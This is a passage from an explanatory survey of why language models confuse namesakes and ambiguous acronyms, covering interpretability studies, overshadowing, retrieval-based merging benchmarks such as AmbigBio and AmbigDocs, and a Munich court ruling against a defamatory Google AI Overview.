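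Hribach and colleagues won with an F1 of 0.907, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. For an acronym that appeared in training, their system added up to six labelled examples to the prompt, including examples of other meanings so that the model would not default to the most common one. For an unfamiliar acronym whose candidate meanings were worded similarly, it used stricter instructions that favoured the more technical option. Switching between the two prompts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.857 to 0.894, and combining several models brought the system's score to 0.907.

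Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. One labelled example in the paper's sample prompt contains the words "EP embranchement particulier", yet its label marks every option as false, including that one.

### Glossary, document or question

A local glossary can supply meanings of private vocabulary that a model never encountered in training. Hribach and colleagues built one from public railway glossaries, SNCF documentation and the training data, and put the relevant entries into each prompt. They did not test the system without the glossary, so its contribution is unknown.

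Glossary entries should probably include definitions as well as long forms. When Haffoudhi and colleagues removed the candidates' descriptions from a test on fan wikis, LELA's accuracy fell by about ten points. GLADIS provides only the long forms, which may be another reason scores on it are low.

A glossary fails when it omits the intended meaning. Another of the railway study's sample prompts contains the phrase "les trains MA et ME 120". The options for "MA" include *marchandise* (freight), which looks like the natural reading for a type of train, but the prompt's glossary entries leave it out while including *maladie* (illness) and "movement authority". A model that relied too heavily on the glossary would choose one of the listed meanings. Even a complete glossary only narrows the choice if the organisation uses the letters in several ways. A hospital's entry for MR would have to list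 all three meanings, and the reader would still need to work out which one applied.

The surrounding document can often make an acronym's meaning clear. If the writer has spelled it out, a program can use that definition, and if not, the nearby words may be enough, as they usually were for MR. This fails when there is little text, as when a user types "How many of our patients have MR?" into an assistant. It also fails when a program applies one definition throughout a document that uses the acronym in two ways. General models may be less reliable at interpreting acronyms in clinical notes in languages other than English. Hribach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler in which GPT-4 did well on English clinical acronyms but markedly worse on German and Portuguese ones.

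When the user wrote the acronym, asking them is the most direct way to resolve it. A user who wants to know how many patients have MR can say at once that they mean the heart condition. Asking requires no glossary, so it works even for an acronym that the user's team invented last week. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

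But the person available to answer often didn't write the acronym. A program that processes last year's discharge summaries has nobody to ask, and the doctor who wrote a note may have left the hospital. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues therefore propose asking while the clinician is still typing. The record system would highlight an ambiguous abbreviation and offer its possible meanings, and the clinician would confirm one. They describe an existing prototype, rCARD, that suggests meanings this way, but they did not test whether such prompts reduce errors or how often clinicians would dismiss them.

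A patient who pastes a hospital letter into an assistant and asks what "MR" means cannot choose between mitral regurgitation and modified release, because that is what they want to find out. The assistant can still ask for the rest of the sentence, which the patient can copy without understanding it.

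## Why models mix up namesakes internally

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises it many times before producing a word of its reply. Conflation presumably starts somewhere in those revisions. Some researchers look for it by measuring the vectors and the replies, which can reveal correlations. Others change the training data or the vectors and check whether the errors change too, which can show causation. The current explanation of conflation relies on both methods, but some of its steps are supported only by correlations.

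### How context separates two Georgias

The word "Georgia" starts as the same vector whether the text is about the country or the US state. The model then passes the vector through a stack of layers, most of which add information from the preceding words. Sakata and colleagues tested how much this separates the vectors of namesakes in GPT-2, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

They treated each entity's mentions as points and drew a cluster around their centre. Purity is the share of mentions in the cluster that refer to that entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. Suppose the cluster for the state of Georgia holds 100 mentions, 80 of them about the state, and another 20 mentions of the state lie outside it. Purity and inverse purity are then both 0.8, and so is F1, their harmonic mean. An F1 of 1 would mean perfect separation.

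At their best layers, the five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on names shared by more than one entity, averaged over levels of ambiguity. For Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0, before any context, to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. In a plot, mentions of the two Georgias are mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 8. The models scored somewhat lower, 0.66 to 0.8, at grouping different names for one entity.

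Sakata and colleagues gave the models each sentence twice in a row and took the name's vector from the second copy. These models process text from left to right, so a name's vector can reflect only the text up to that point. In "Michael Jordan's lecture on statistics ran long", every useful clue comes after the name, so the model has those clues only when it reaches the name in the second copy. The scores therefore show how well a model can separate namesakes once it has processed the whole sentence. They probably overstate the separation at a name's first appearance, and users normally type a question only once. The model can still combine the name and the clue at later words, and a model that reasons in writing may repeat the name, but the study didn't test either.

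The scores also show only that the vectors contain the distinction, not that the model uses it. Sakata and colleagues compressed each vector to 20 numbers because even random vectors score well in thousands of dimensions. They used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities.

A further experiment came closer to testing whether the model uses this information. The researchers asked Llama-2 13B "Does X refer to A or B?" and replaced the vector at X with one taken from a real mention, for instance of San Diego. The model chose the right entity about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the researchers changed the vector directly, this result shows that later layers can extract an entity's identity from it. But how well an entity's vectors were separated correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.18), so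 poor separation explains few of the wrong choices.

The measure can also detect a confusion only if both entities are in the collection. If a model mixes up Barack and Michelle Obama but the collection mentions only one of them, the score doesn't change. The collection leaves out rare entities, so the measure probably misses many mix-ups involving obscure namesakes.

### A first name on its own

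Without context, a model has little information about which bearer of a name is meant, beyond how often each appeared in its training data. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) measured this in early models by giving them a first name and recording the most likely next word. Given only "Donald", GPT-2 XL assigned 70.8% probability to "Trump". The figure was 99.0% after a phrase about a CNN report, and still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", although Donald was the fifteenth most common male name in the US census data used in the study.

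Context sometimes only switched the model's prediction from one celebrity to another. After "Marco", the model predicted "Rubio" with 98.1% probability when the name followed a phrase mentioning CNN, and "Polo" with 68.4% when it followed a phrase about a new biography.

The type of training text seems to matter. On average over four prompts, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, completed the names of 44.7% of prominent people in the news, while the original GPT, which was trained on fiction, completed 5.3%. But the models also differ in size and design, so this comparison is only suggestive.

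### Overshadowing

*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* used "overshadowing" to mean that a popular entity keeps an entity linker from finding a rarer one. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the term for a broader failure in language models, in which a common pattern leads the model to disregard part of the question. When they asked the model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They searched OLMo's public training text and counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. This is only a correlation between the training text and the model's answer, and the count of zero suggests that the search missed many mentions.

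Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then proposed a formula. It applies to pairs of facts whose wording is partly shared and partly distinct. For Michael Jordan, the pair might be:

- The athlete Michael Jordan studied geography.
- The statistician Michael Jordan studied psychology.

The words "The", "Michael Jordan" and "studied" are shared, and "athlete" and "statistician" tell the two men apart. Overshadowing occurs if the model completes the statistician's sentence with "geography". The relative hallucination rate is

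R = HR / RR

where HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is how often it gives the common answer to the common question. Suppose it answers "geography" for 57% of prompts about the statistician and 95% of prompts about the athlete. Then R = 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6. Dividing by RR prevents a model from looking good merely because it never learned the common fact.

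The 2025 paper's law relates R to three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is how many times more often the common fact appears in training, L is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words, and S is model size. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Each formula holds the other two quantities fixed.

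To illustrate the law with made-up values, suppose α = 0.3, P_c = 1 and logarithms are in base 10. If the training text has 1,000 sentences about the athlete's degree and 10 about the statistician's, P is 100 and the error R is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Adding 90 sentences about the statistician's degree, which makes ten times as many as before, lowers P to 10 and halves R to 0.3.

The question "Where did the statistician Michael Jordan study?" has six shared words and one distinguishing word, so the length term L is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. (The researchers count tokens, but this example counts words for simplicity.) Replacing "statistician" with "Berkeley statistics professor" lowers L to (6 + 3) / 3 = 3. The law predicts fewer errors for the fuller description, and more errors when a long question has only one distinguishing word.

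The law cannot hold for every ratio. With the same made-up constants, a ratio of 10,000:1 gives R = 1.2, meaning the model would produce "geography" more often for the statistician than for the athlete. Zhang and colleagues tested ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, but mentions of a celebrity may well outnumber those of an obscure namesake by far more than 100:1.

### Do the results carry over to current models?

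The evidence on frequency is causal, because the researchers set the ratio in the training data themselves. The table gives results from the 2024 paper for random token sequences and for invented statements about where events took place.

| Model and material | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, random sequences | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B, random sequences | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
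| Pythia 160M, random sequences | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, event locations | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia 410M, event locations | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

In every row, the relative hallucination rate rises with the imbalance. The effect of model size is much less clear. Across the five Pythia models trained on random sequences, the average rate rose from 77.3% for the smallest to 82.1% for a model over 17 times its size, but at an imbalance of 100:1 the smallest did worse than the largest. In Haffoudhi and colleagues' acronym tests, accuracy rose steeply from the smallest Qwen3 model to the larger ones.

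In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues used curves fitted to synthetic data to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 54%. That is a good match, but the largest model had 13 billion parameters, the synthetic data contained at most about 20 million tokens, and none of the tasks involved two people with the same name.

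For large commercial models, the researchers could vary only the length of the question, and they report single examples. When they told GPT-4o to put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive, but it answered 50% when the dead cat was one item in a longer description.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of more recent models in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each of the 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model has to choose between the two names without searching the web.

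| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |

When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight versions made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The researchers used Gemini to help write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others. Newer models have since replaced all four.

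Missing knowledge doesn't account for most of these errors. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, in two simpler questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning answered both correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

Fame doesn't explain these errors either. All eight versions made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. Hu, Tong and colleagues conclude that specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an award or a field, lead models to the wrong person. They did not measure how often those associations appear in the training text, so this remains an interpretation. Their mathematical argument is also limited, because its main theorem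 assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. The theorem therefore describes what happens if a model ignores the clue, but not why it would.

Fame may matter more for true namesakes than it does in this test. The scientists here have different names and the prompt gives both, so the model never has to identify the less famous of two people who share a name.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) directly compared the popularity of wrong and right answers for six models that are now old. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. The lower end of that range is not evidence of bias toward popular answers, since two answers picked at random would give about 50%.

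The results also differ by topic. When GPT-3.5 gave the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, the median popularity was 186 for its answer and 75 for the true city. When it named the wrong film director, the median was 5 for its answer and 21 for the true director, so its wrong answers tended to be more obscure than the correct ones. In many comparisons, models also assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer if it was popular or often appeared alongside the subject of the question. These are correlations, and Wikipedia counts only approximate training data.

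### Amplifying the neglected clue

If a model gives too little weight to "statistician", one remedy is to calculate how the word changes the model's predictions and amplify that change. Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with a form of contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions before choosing the next token.

Their method, CoDA, hides words in the prompt to find one that the model is neglecting. It then scores each possible next token by how much more likely the hidden word makes it:

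score = log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | prompt with the word hidden)

Suppose the model gives "geography" a probability of 50% with "statistician" in the prompt and 70% without it. "Psychology" gets 30% with the word and 5% without it. Ordinary decoding would pick "geography", but CoDA picks "psychology" because it scores log(0.30 / 0.05) = 1.79, while "geography" scores log(0.50 / 0.70) = −0.34 (natural logarithms). To keep very unlikely tokens from winning, CoDA considers only those with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

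The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with ordinary decoding first.

| Test | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with an unusual ending that the prompt asks for | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| Questions on a passage with an altered fact | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Random sequences | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

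These gains are large, but the models started from low scores and still failed more than half the items on three of the four tests. Asking them to reason step by step slightly lowered their scores on event times, whereas extra reasoning sharply cut Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on the scientist questions. CoDA's gains also shrink as the imbalance grows.

For namesakes the method has a more basic limit. "Where did Michael Jordan study?" contains no neglected word to amplify.

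### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

A model that has little information about someone can decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found internal signals that affect this choice in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some components of the models were active almost only on the last token of known names, and others almost only on the last token of unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" component and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

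The researchers then changed the signals by adding a multiple of a component's direction d to the model's vector x:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer. Across all the questions, however, adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly.

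The signals also affect which facts the model retrieves. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to familiar names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention, even for familiar names.

These are interventions, so they show that the signals can cause a refusal or an invented answer. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, and the effects were weaker in the 9B model, so the interventions may exaggerate what the signals do in normal use.

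Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in its model Claude in March 2025. Its summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that recognising a familiar entity inhibits it, and that Claude may invent an answer if it recognises the name but lacks the particular fact.

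This could be especially bad for an obscure person with a famous name. If a user asks where the mycologist Michael Jordan studied, the name may activate the "known" signal because of the basketball player. The model would then be less likely to say it doesn't know, and more likely to retrieve the player's education. It would be more likely to say "I don't know" if asked about an equally obscure mycologist with an unusual name.

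That prediction is an inference, since neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Anthropic's summary reports a test on namesakes, and the word "mycologist" before the name might weaken the "known" signal. The prediction does fit the results for entity linkers, which did well on rare entities with distinctive names and badly on rare entities that shared a name with a popular one. A direct test would measure the signal for famous and obscure bearers of the same name, reduce it for the obscure ones, and check whether the model declined to answer more often.

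*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) introduces NameRank, the share of 36 models that recognise a person from a name and a short identifying phrase. This measure could help researchers study conflation without examining the models' internals, but a fluent biography of the wrong person and a refusal both score zero. Counting them separately would show whether people with famous namesakes get more wrong biographies and fewer refusals.

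### Extracting a knowledge base from GPT-5.1

Another way to look for conflation is to have a model write out what it knows and check whether it keeps entities separate. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) did this with GPT-5.1 in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They asked for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each entity in the answers, and so on. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, has about 1.6 million entities and 38.4 million facts.

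"Munich" may mean the city in one fact and the 2005 film in another, so Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski gave each entity an identifier and a short description. For each new mention, GPT-5-mini compared its source fact with up to five existing entries and chose one, or answered that none matched or that it was unsure. The request for further facts then included the description, so that GPT-5.1 would write about the film and not the city.

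A simpler program that treats everything with the same name as one entity would have conflated 131,990 entities that share 41,275 names. The researchers checked samples of 100 decisions by hand to see how often their own method was wrong.

| Error | Rate |
|---|---|
| False merge of two entities with the same name | 2% |
| False merge of two entities with different names | 9% |
| False split of one entity mentioned twice under the same name | 0% |
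| False split of one entity with different names | 5% |

With samples this small, the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 3%. The 5% is probably too low, because the check for duplicates covered only entries with similar names. Even so, the method kept 309 different entities named "Faculty of Law" separate. Most of the false merges joined entities with different names, so a shared name was not the main source of conflation in this system.

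These rates measure GPT-5-mini's matching decisions, not confusion inside GPT-5.1. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski write that language models have no built-in representation of entities, which seems to contradict the separate clusters that Sakata and colleagues found. Both can be true if a model has no permanent identifier for each Munich but can form distinct vectors once the context indicates which one is meant.

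In a manual check of 200 extracted facts, 94.5% were true, 2% were false, and the rest were uncertain. This limits how often GPT-5.1 could be confusing namesakes overall when it has a description. But the check covered facts of every kind, most of them probably about entities with no famous namesake, so the error rate for obscure people with famous names could be much higher.

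## How search-based answers merge two entities into one

A search for "Michael Jordan" can return pages about several people, and a model may describe them as one man. Retrieval should still help people with famous namesakes. A model that overlooks the mycologist Michael Jordan in favor of the basketball player, an error called overshadowing, no longer has to rely on memory if the search returns the mycologist's page.

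A typical retrieval system splits pages into short passages, finds the ones that best match the query and puts the top few into the model's prompt. Pages about different people with the same name all contain that name, so several of them can rank highly. A passage from the middle of an article may call its subject only "Jordan" or "he", so the article's title is the main clue to which Jordan it means. Because the user asked about one person and all the passages seem to be about him, the model can combine details from several people into a fluent account of someone who never existed, with a correct citation after every sentence. Giving models documents to answer from also tends to make them ask fewer clarifying questions.

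*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach of the same name. Wikipedia supports both dates, but nothing in the model's paragraph suggests that it describes two people, so a reader would conclude that Hanley died young.

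The model had enough information to avoid this, because Chiang and Lee left the article titles in the prompt, including the bracketed labels that Wikipedia uses to separate namesakes. But they also asked for a biography of "the person", and each of the two worked examples in the prompt described a single individual. A prompt that didn't imply there was only one person might have produced less merging. However, real users also assume there is only one when they type a name and ask who it is.

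### Two ways to score the same biography

FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a common way to check long answers. An evaluator, usually another language model, splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. It then checks each fact separately:

FS(y) = (1 / |A|) Σ 1[C supports a]

Here y is the text, A is its list of atomic facts, |A| is the number of facts, and C is the knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The sum runs over every fact a in A. The term 1[...] equals 1 if some page in C supports the fact and 0 if none does, so the score is the share of facts supported somewhere in C.

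The Hanley paragraph scores 100% because one page supports the birth and another supports the death. Citation recall, which measures whether the cited documents support the text, has the same flaw.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"), adds a grouping step. Two facts go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they concern the same person. The evaluator then uses entity linking to find the one entity that best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that entity's page:

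D-FS(y) = (1 / |A|) Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ* supports a]

The outer sum runs over the groups, and the inner sum runs over the facts in group i. Cᵢ* is the part of the knowledge source about the entity matched to that group.

Suppose a paragraph about Dick Hanley has ten facts, six from the swimmer's page and four from the coach's. All ten are supported, so FActScore is 10/10. A reader would take them all to be about one man, so D-FActScore treats them as one group and checks them against the best-matching page, the swimmer's. That page supports six of them, so D-FActScore is 6/10. If the model had written "There are two Dick Hanleys" and described each in turn, the facts would form two groups, each checked against its own page, and both scores would be 100%.

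The grouping depends on how the text reads, not on where the facts came from. This makes the measure useful because the same ten facts can inform or mislead readers, depending on whether the writer separates the two men.

A model-generated biography of John Hemming, reported by Chiang and Lee, shows how FActScore and D-FActScore differ. It begins with the historian and explorer of the Amazon, born in Vancouver in 1935, then adds Clapham Grammar School from a second Hemming's page and a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford, from a third's. Its FActScore is 100% because every fact has support on at least one page. D-FActScore requires all the facts to match a single page, since the text reads as one person's life. That score is 71%, meaning about five in seven facts fit the best-matching Hemming.

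The measure counts all facts equally, so a biography of twenty facts loses only five points if one of them is a namesake's criminal conviction. It also doesn't penalise silently guessing which person the user means. One biography in the study describes only John Stewart, a Northern Irish politician, and scores 92% on both measures, but it wouldn't help a user who wanted a different John Stewart.

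D-FActScore also needs a source that already keeps the namesakes apart, as Wikipedia does. Chiang and Lee consider a doctoral student with no Wikipedia article. To check a biography of her, an evaluator would first have to solve the original problem by working out which LinkedIn profile and publication pages belong to the same person.

### The test on 500 names

For a larger test, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio from 500 names picked at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. On average, 4.6 people share each name. For each name, a search supplied five 100-word passages, which covered about 2.2 of those people, and five models wrote a biography from the passages. GPT-3.5 split the biographies into facts and groups, and ChatGPT checked the facts.

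| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 96.7 | 95.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0 | 87.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 94.2 | 88.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.8 | 86.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.6 | 86.0 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The last two columns explain most of the pattern. ChatGPT's answers covered 2.3 people per name on average and made it clear that they were different people. Llama 2 13B used facts about 1.6 people on average but nearly always presented them as one person. The 70B version was better at indicating that there was a second person, but it also included facts about more people, so its score hardly changed.

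The automatic method probably underestimates the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore. Three paid annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models by hand. For Llama 2 13B, they found a gap of 16.4 points, compared with 8.9 from the automatic method on the same texts. For ChatGPT, the gap was 6.2 points by hand and 2.4 by the automatic method. In the human scores, Llama 2 13B beat Tulu on FActScore, 94.8 to 91.9, partly because it copied sentences from the passages, but lost on D-FActScore, 78.4 to 83.2.

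Popularity had little effect on which person a model chose. When a model wrote about only one person although the passages covered several, it picked the one with the most Wikipedia page views 45% to 55% of the time, roughly what a random choice between two people would give. Entity linkers and models working from memory favour the famous bearers of a name much more strongly. A plausible reason is that the passages give the obscure person as much space as the famous one.

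### AmbigDocs

AmbigBio covers only biographies of people. Lee and colleagues built AmbigDocs, which includes the questions about Michael Jordan and Senator Grundy, to test answers to short factual questions about anything that shares its name with something else.

Lee and colleagues started from pairs of passages that described different entities with the same name and shared a run of four to nine words. Passages with this much overlap tend to discuss the same kind of thing, while those with a longer match are usually nearly identical. GPT-4 wrote questions that the two passages in a pair answer differently, and the researchers used its output to train a smaller model that wrote most of the rest. Another model checked that each passage supported its answer. This and other filters removed about a third of the questions. The researchers then looked for answers about the other entities with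 the same name.

The dataset has 36,098 questions covering 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. When Lee and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand, four had a wrong answer and two relied on a passage that discussed more than one entity with the same name.

The question "What is the state where Judge Day was born?" illustrates the five types of reply they distinguish. They want a model to give only the first.

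| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | Charles Bernard Day was born in Alabama, Edward William Day in Rhode Island and William Louis Day in Ohio. |
| Partial | William Louis Day was born in Ohio, and Charles Bernard Day in Alabama. |
| Ambiguous | Judge Day's birth state was Ohio. |
| Merged | Judge Day was born in Ohio, Alabama and Rhode Island. |
| No answer | The context does not provide information. |

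When a model gives an "ambiguous" answer, it guesses which entity the user means without saying so. A "merged" answer usually conflates different entities. How misleading a merged answer is depends on the fact in question. A person can't be born in three states, so a reader would notice something wrong with the reply about Judge Day. But a senator can serve twice, so the merged answer about Senator Grundy looks plausible.

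Lee and colleagues gave each model up to five passages that contained the answers, in random order, and told it to use only those passages. The table shows the percentage of replies of each type when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
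| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.5 |

The models differ widely in how often they give a complete answer, but all of them merged entities about a fifth of the time. The scoring program may inflate that figure slightly. It works by matching words and labels a reply "merged" if it fits no other category, which includes replies that properly name one entity but leave another unnamed.

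Lee and colleagues also scored replies from 0 to 1 on how much of each correct answer they contained together with the right entity's name. GPT-4 scored 0.82 with only one passage but 0.47 with the passages for all the entities that shared a name, so reading comprehension wasn't the main problem. Its score fell further, to 0.36, when a search added related passages.

Two worked examples of a complete answer helped GPT-4 considerably, raising its complete answers to 58.6% and lowering its merged ones to 12.8%. Mistral also gave complete answers more often, but merged just as often as before, and Llama 2 7B got worse. In Chiang and Lee's study, worked examples with ambiguous names made little difference, but those examples described only one bearer of each name. So it seems to matter whether the examples show the model how to keep namesakes apart.

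GPT-3.5 ranked last for complete answers on AmbigDocs, while ChatGPT, which ran on a version of the same model, was the best at separating people in the biography test. The form of the request may explain the difference, since GPT-3.5 answered the AmbigDocs questions in about 18 words on average, which leaves little room to describe three judges. A model's score on one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when the user phrases the request differently.

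Both tests used only models from 2023, so their error rates are outdated. The newer models that Hu, Tong and colleagues tested rarely made mistakes once they had the profiles of two similar scientists, but choosing between two people with different names is easier than writing a summary from whatever pages a search returns.

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the search links, are summaries that a model writes from the search results. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the start-up Oumi found that overviews written with Gemini 3 were correct 91% of the time, but that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers. The analysis covers errors of every kind, so it gives no rate for conflation. It suggests, however, that users who follow the links will often be unable to confirm whom a statement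 is about.

### The Munich ruling

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24" together with "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" to people who typed "Verlagshaus24". Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publisher with 12 imprints, including GeraMond, which specialises in technology and history.

The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It also presented two other companies, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, as names the firm used to make itself harder to identify. A search six days later produced a new overview, according to which Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24 and sent out unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.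 The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews.

The publisher and its subsidiary had no connection with the other two companies and asked for an injunction. Munich Regional Court I granted most of it in its *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May. Whether the other two companies had done any of these things was not at issue.

This mistake was slightly different from the one about Dick Hanley because the companies' names are similar but not identical. "Verlagshaus" means publishing house, "Medienverlag" means media publisher, and both names end in 24. The system treated the two companies as one with several names. To explain the extra names, the overview included a claim that the firm was hiding behind them. The conflation had therefore produced a new allegation, which made the rest look more credible.

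Both overviews cited a warning on a law firm's website. The judges found that the claim about phone calls and Premium Gold bills clearly came from that warning, which doesn't mention the publishers.

Some of the other claims may have had a basis in complaints about Verlagshaus24 itself. Google submitted reviews in which customers described poor service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The judges banned the related claims anyway, because German law required Google to prove damaging statements of fact and anonymous reviews were not proof. The overview may well have mixed real complaints about one business with the alleged conduct of another, which would have made the overview harder for a reader to dismiss.

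Search engines in Germany normally have only limited liability for what they link to. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has held that they need to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation, because checking every page in advance would make search unworkable. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating an AI Overview differently:

- The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end.
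- None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies, so the connection was Google's own statement.
- Google chose to offer the system and is the only party with influence over its algorithms.
- People can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly manage without search results.

The second reason also meant that the publishers had nobody else to sue, because the law firm had written nothing about them. The judges reasoned that if Google weren't liable for the combination either, a company in this position would have no adequate legal protection. The same gap would exist for any conflated answer built from accurate pages.

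Google raised several objections.

| Google's objection | The judges' answer |
|---|---|
| It only displays information from other sites. | The overview is new text, and Google can compare it with its sources. |
| Users can follow the links, and they know not to trust AI blindly. | The overview makes sense by itself and contains no warning. Publishers are liable for misleading headlines for the same reason. |
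| The overviews barely name the publishers. | Readers can identify them, which is enough. |
| Customers really had complained. | The reviews describe bad service, not people lured into subscriptions, and they mention no link to the other companies. |
| The text no longer appears. | Google gave no binding promise, and its algorithms could produce the text again. |

For the first answer, comparing the overview with the cited article would have caught the error, because the article doesn't contain the publishers' names. The same check would have missed the error in the Dick Hanley paragraph, because its source pages all contain that name and support every sentence. To catch that kind of error, a checker also has to establish which Dick Hanley each page is about, as D-FActScore does.

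The publishers had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overviews changed at some point before the judgment, and a later version included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with a "dubious" company mentioned in similar contexts, much like the hatnote at the top of a Wikipedia article. Google attributed the change to a revision by machine learning but didn't explain what prompted it.

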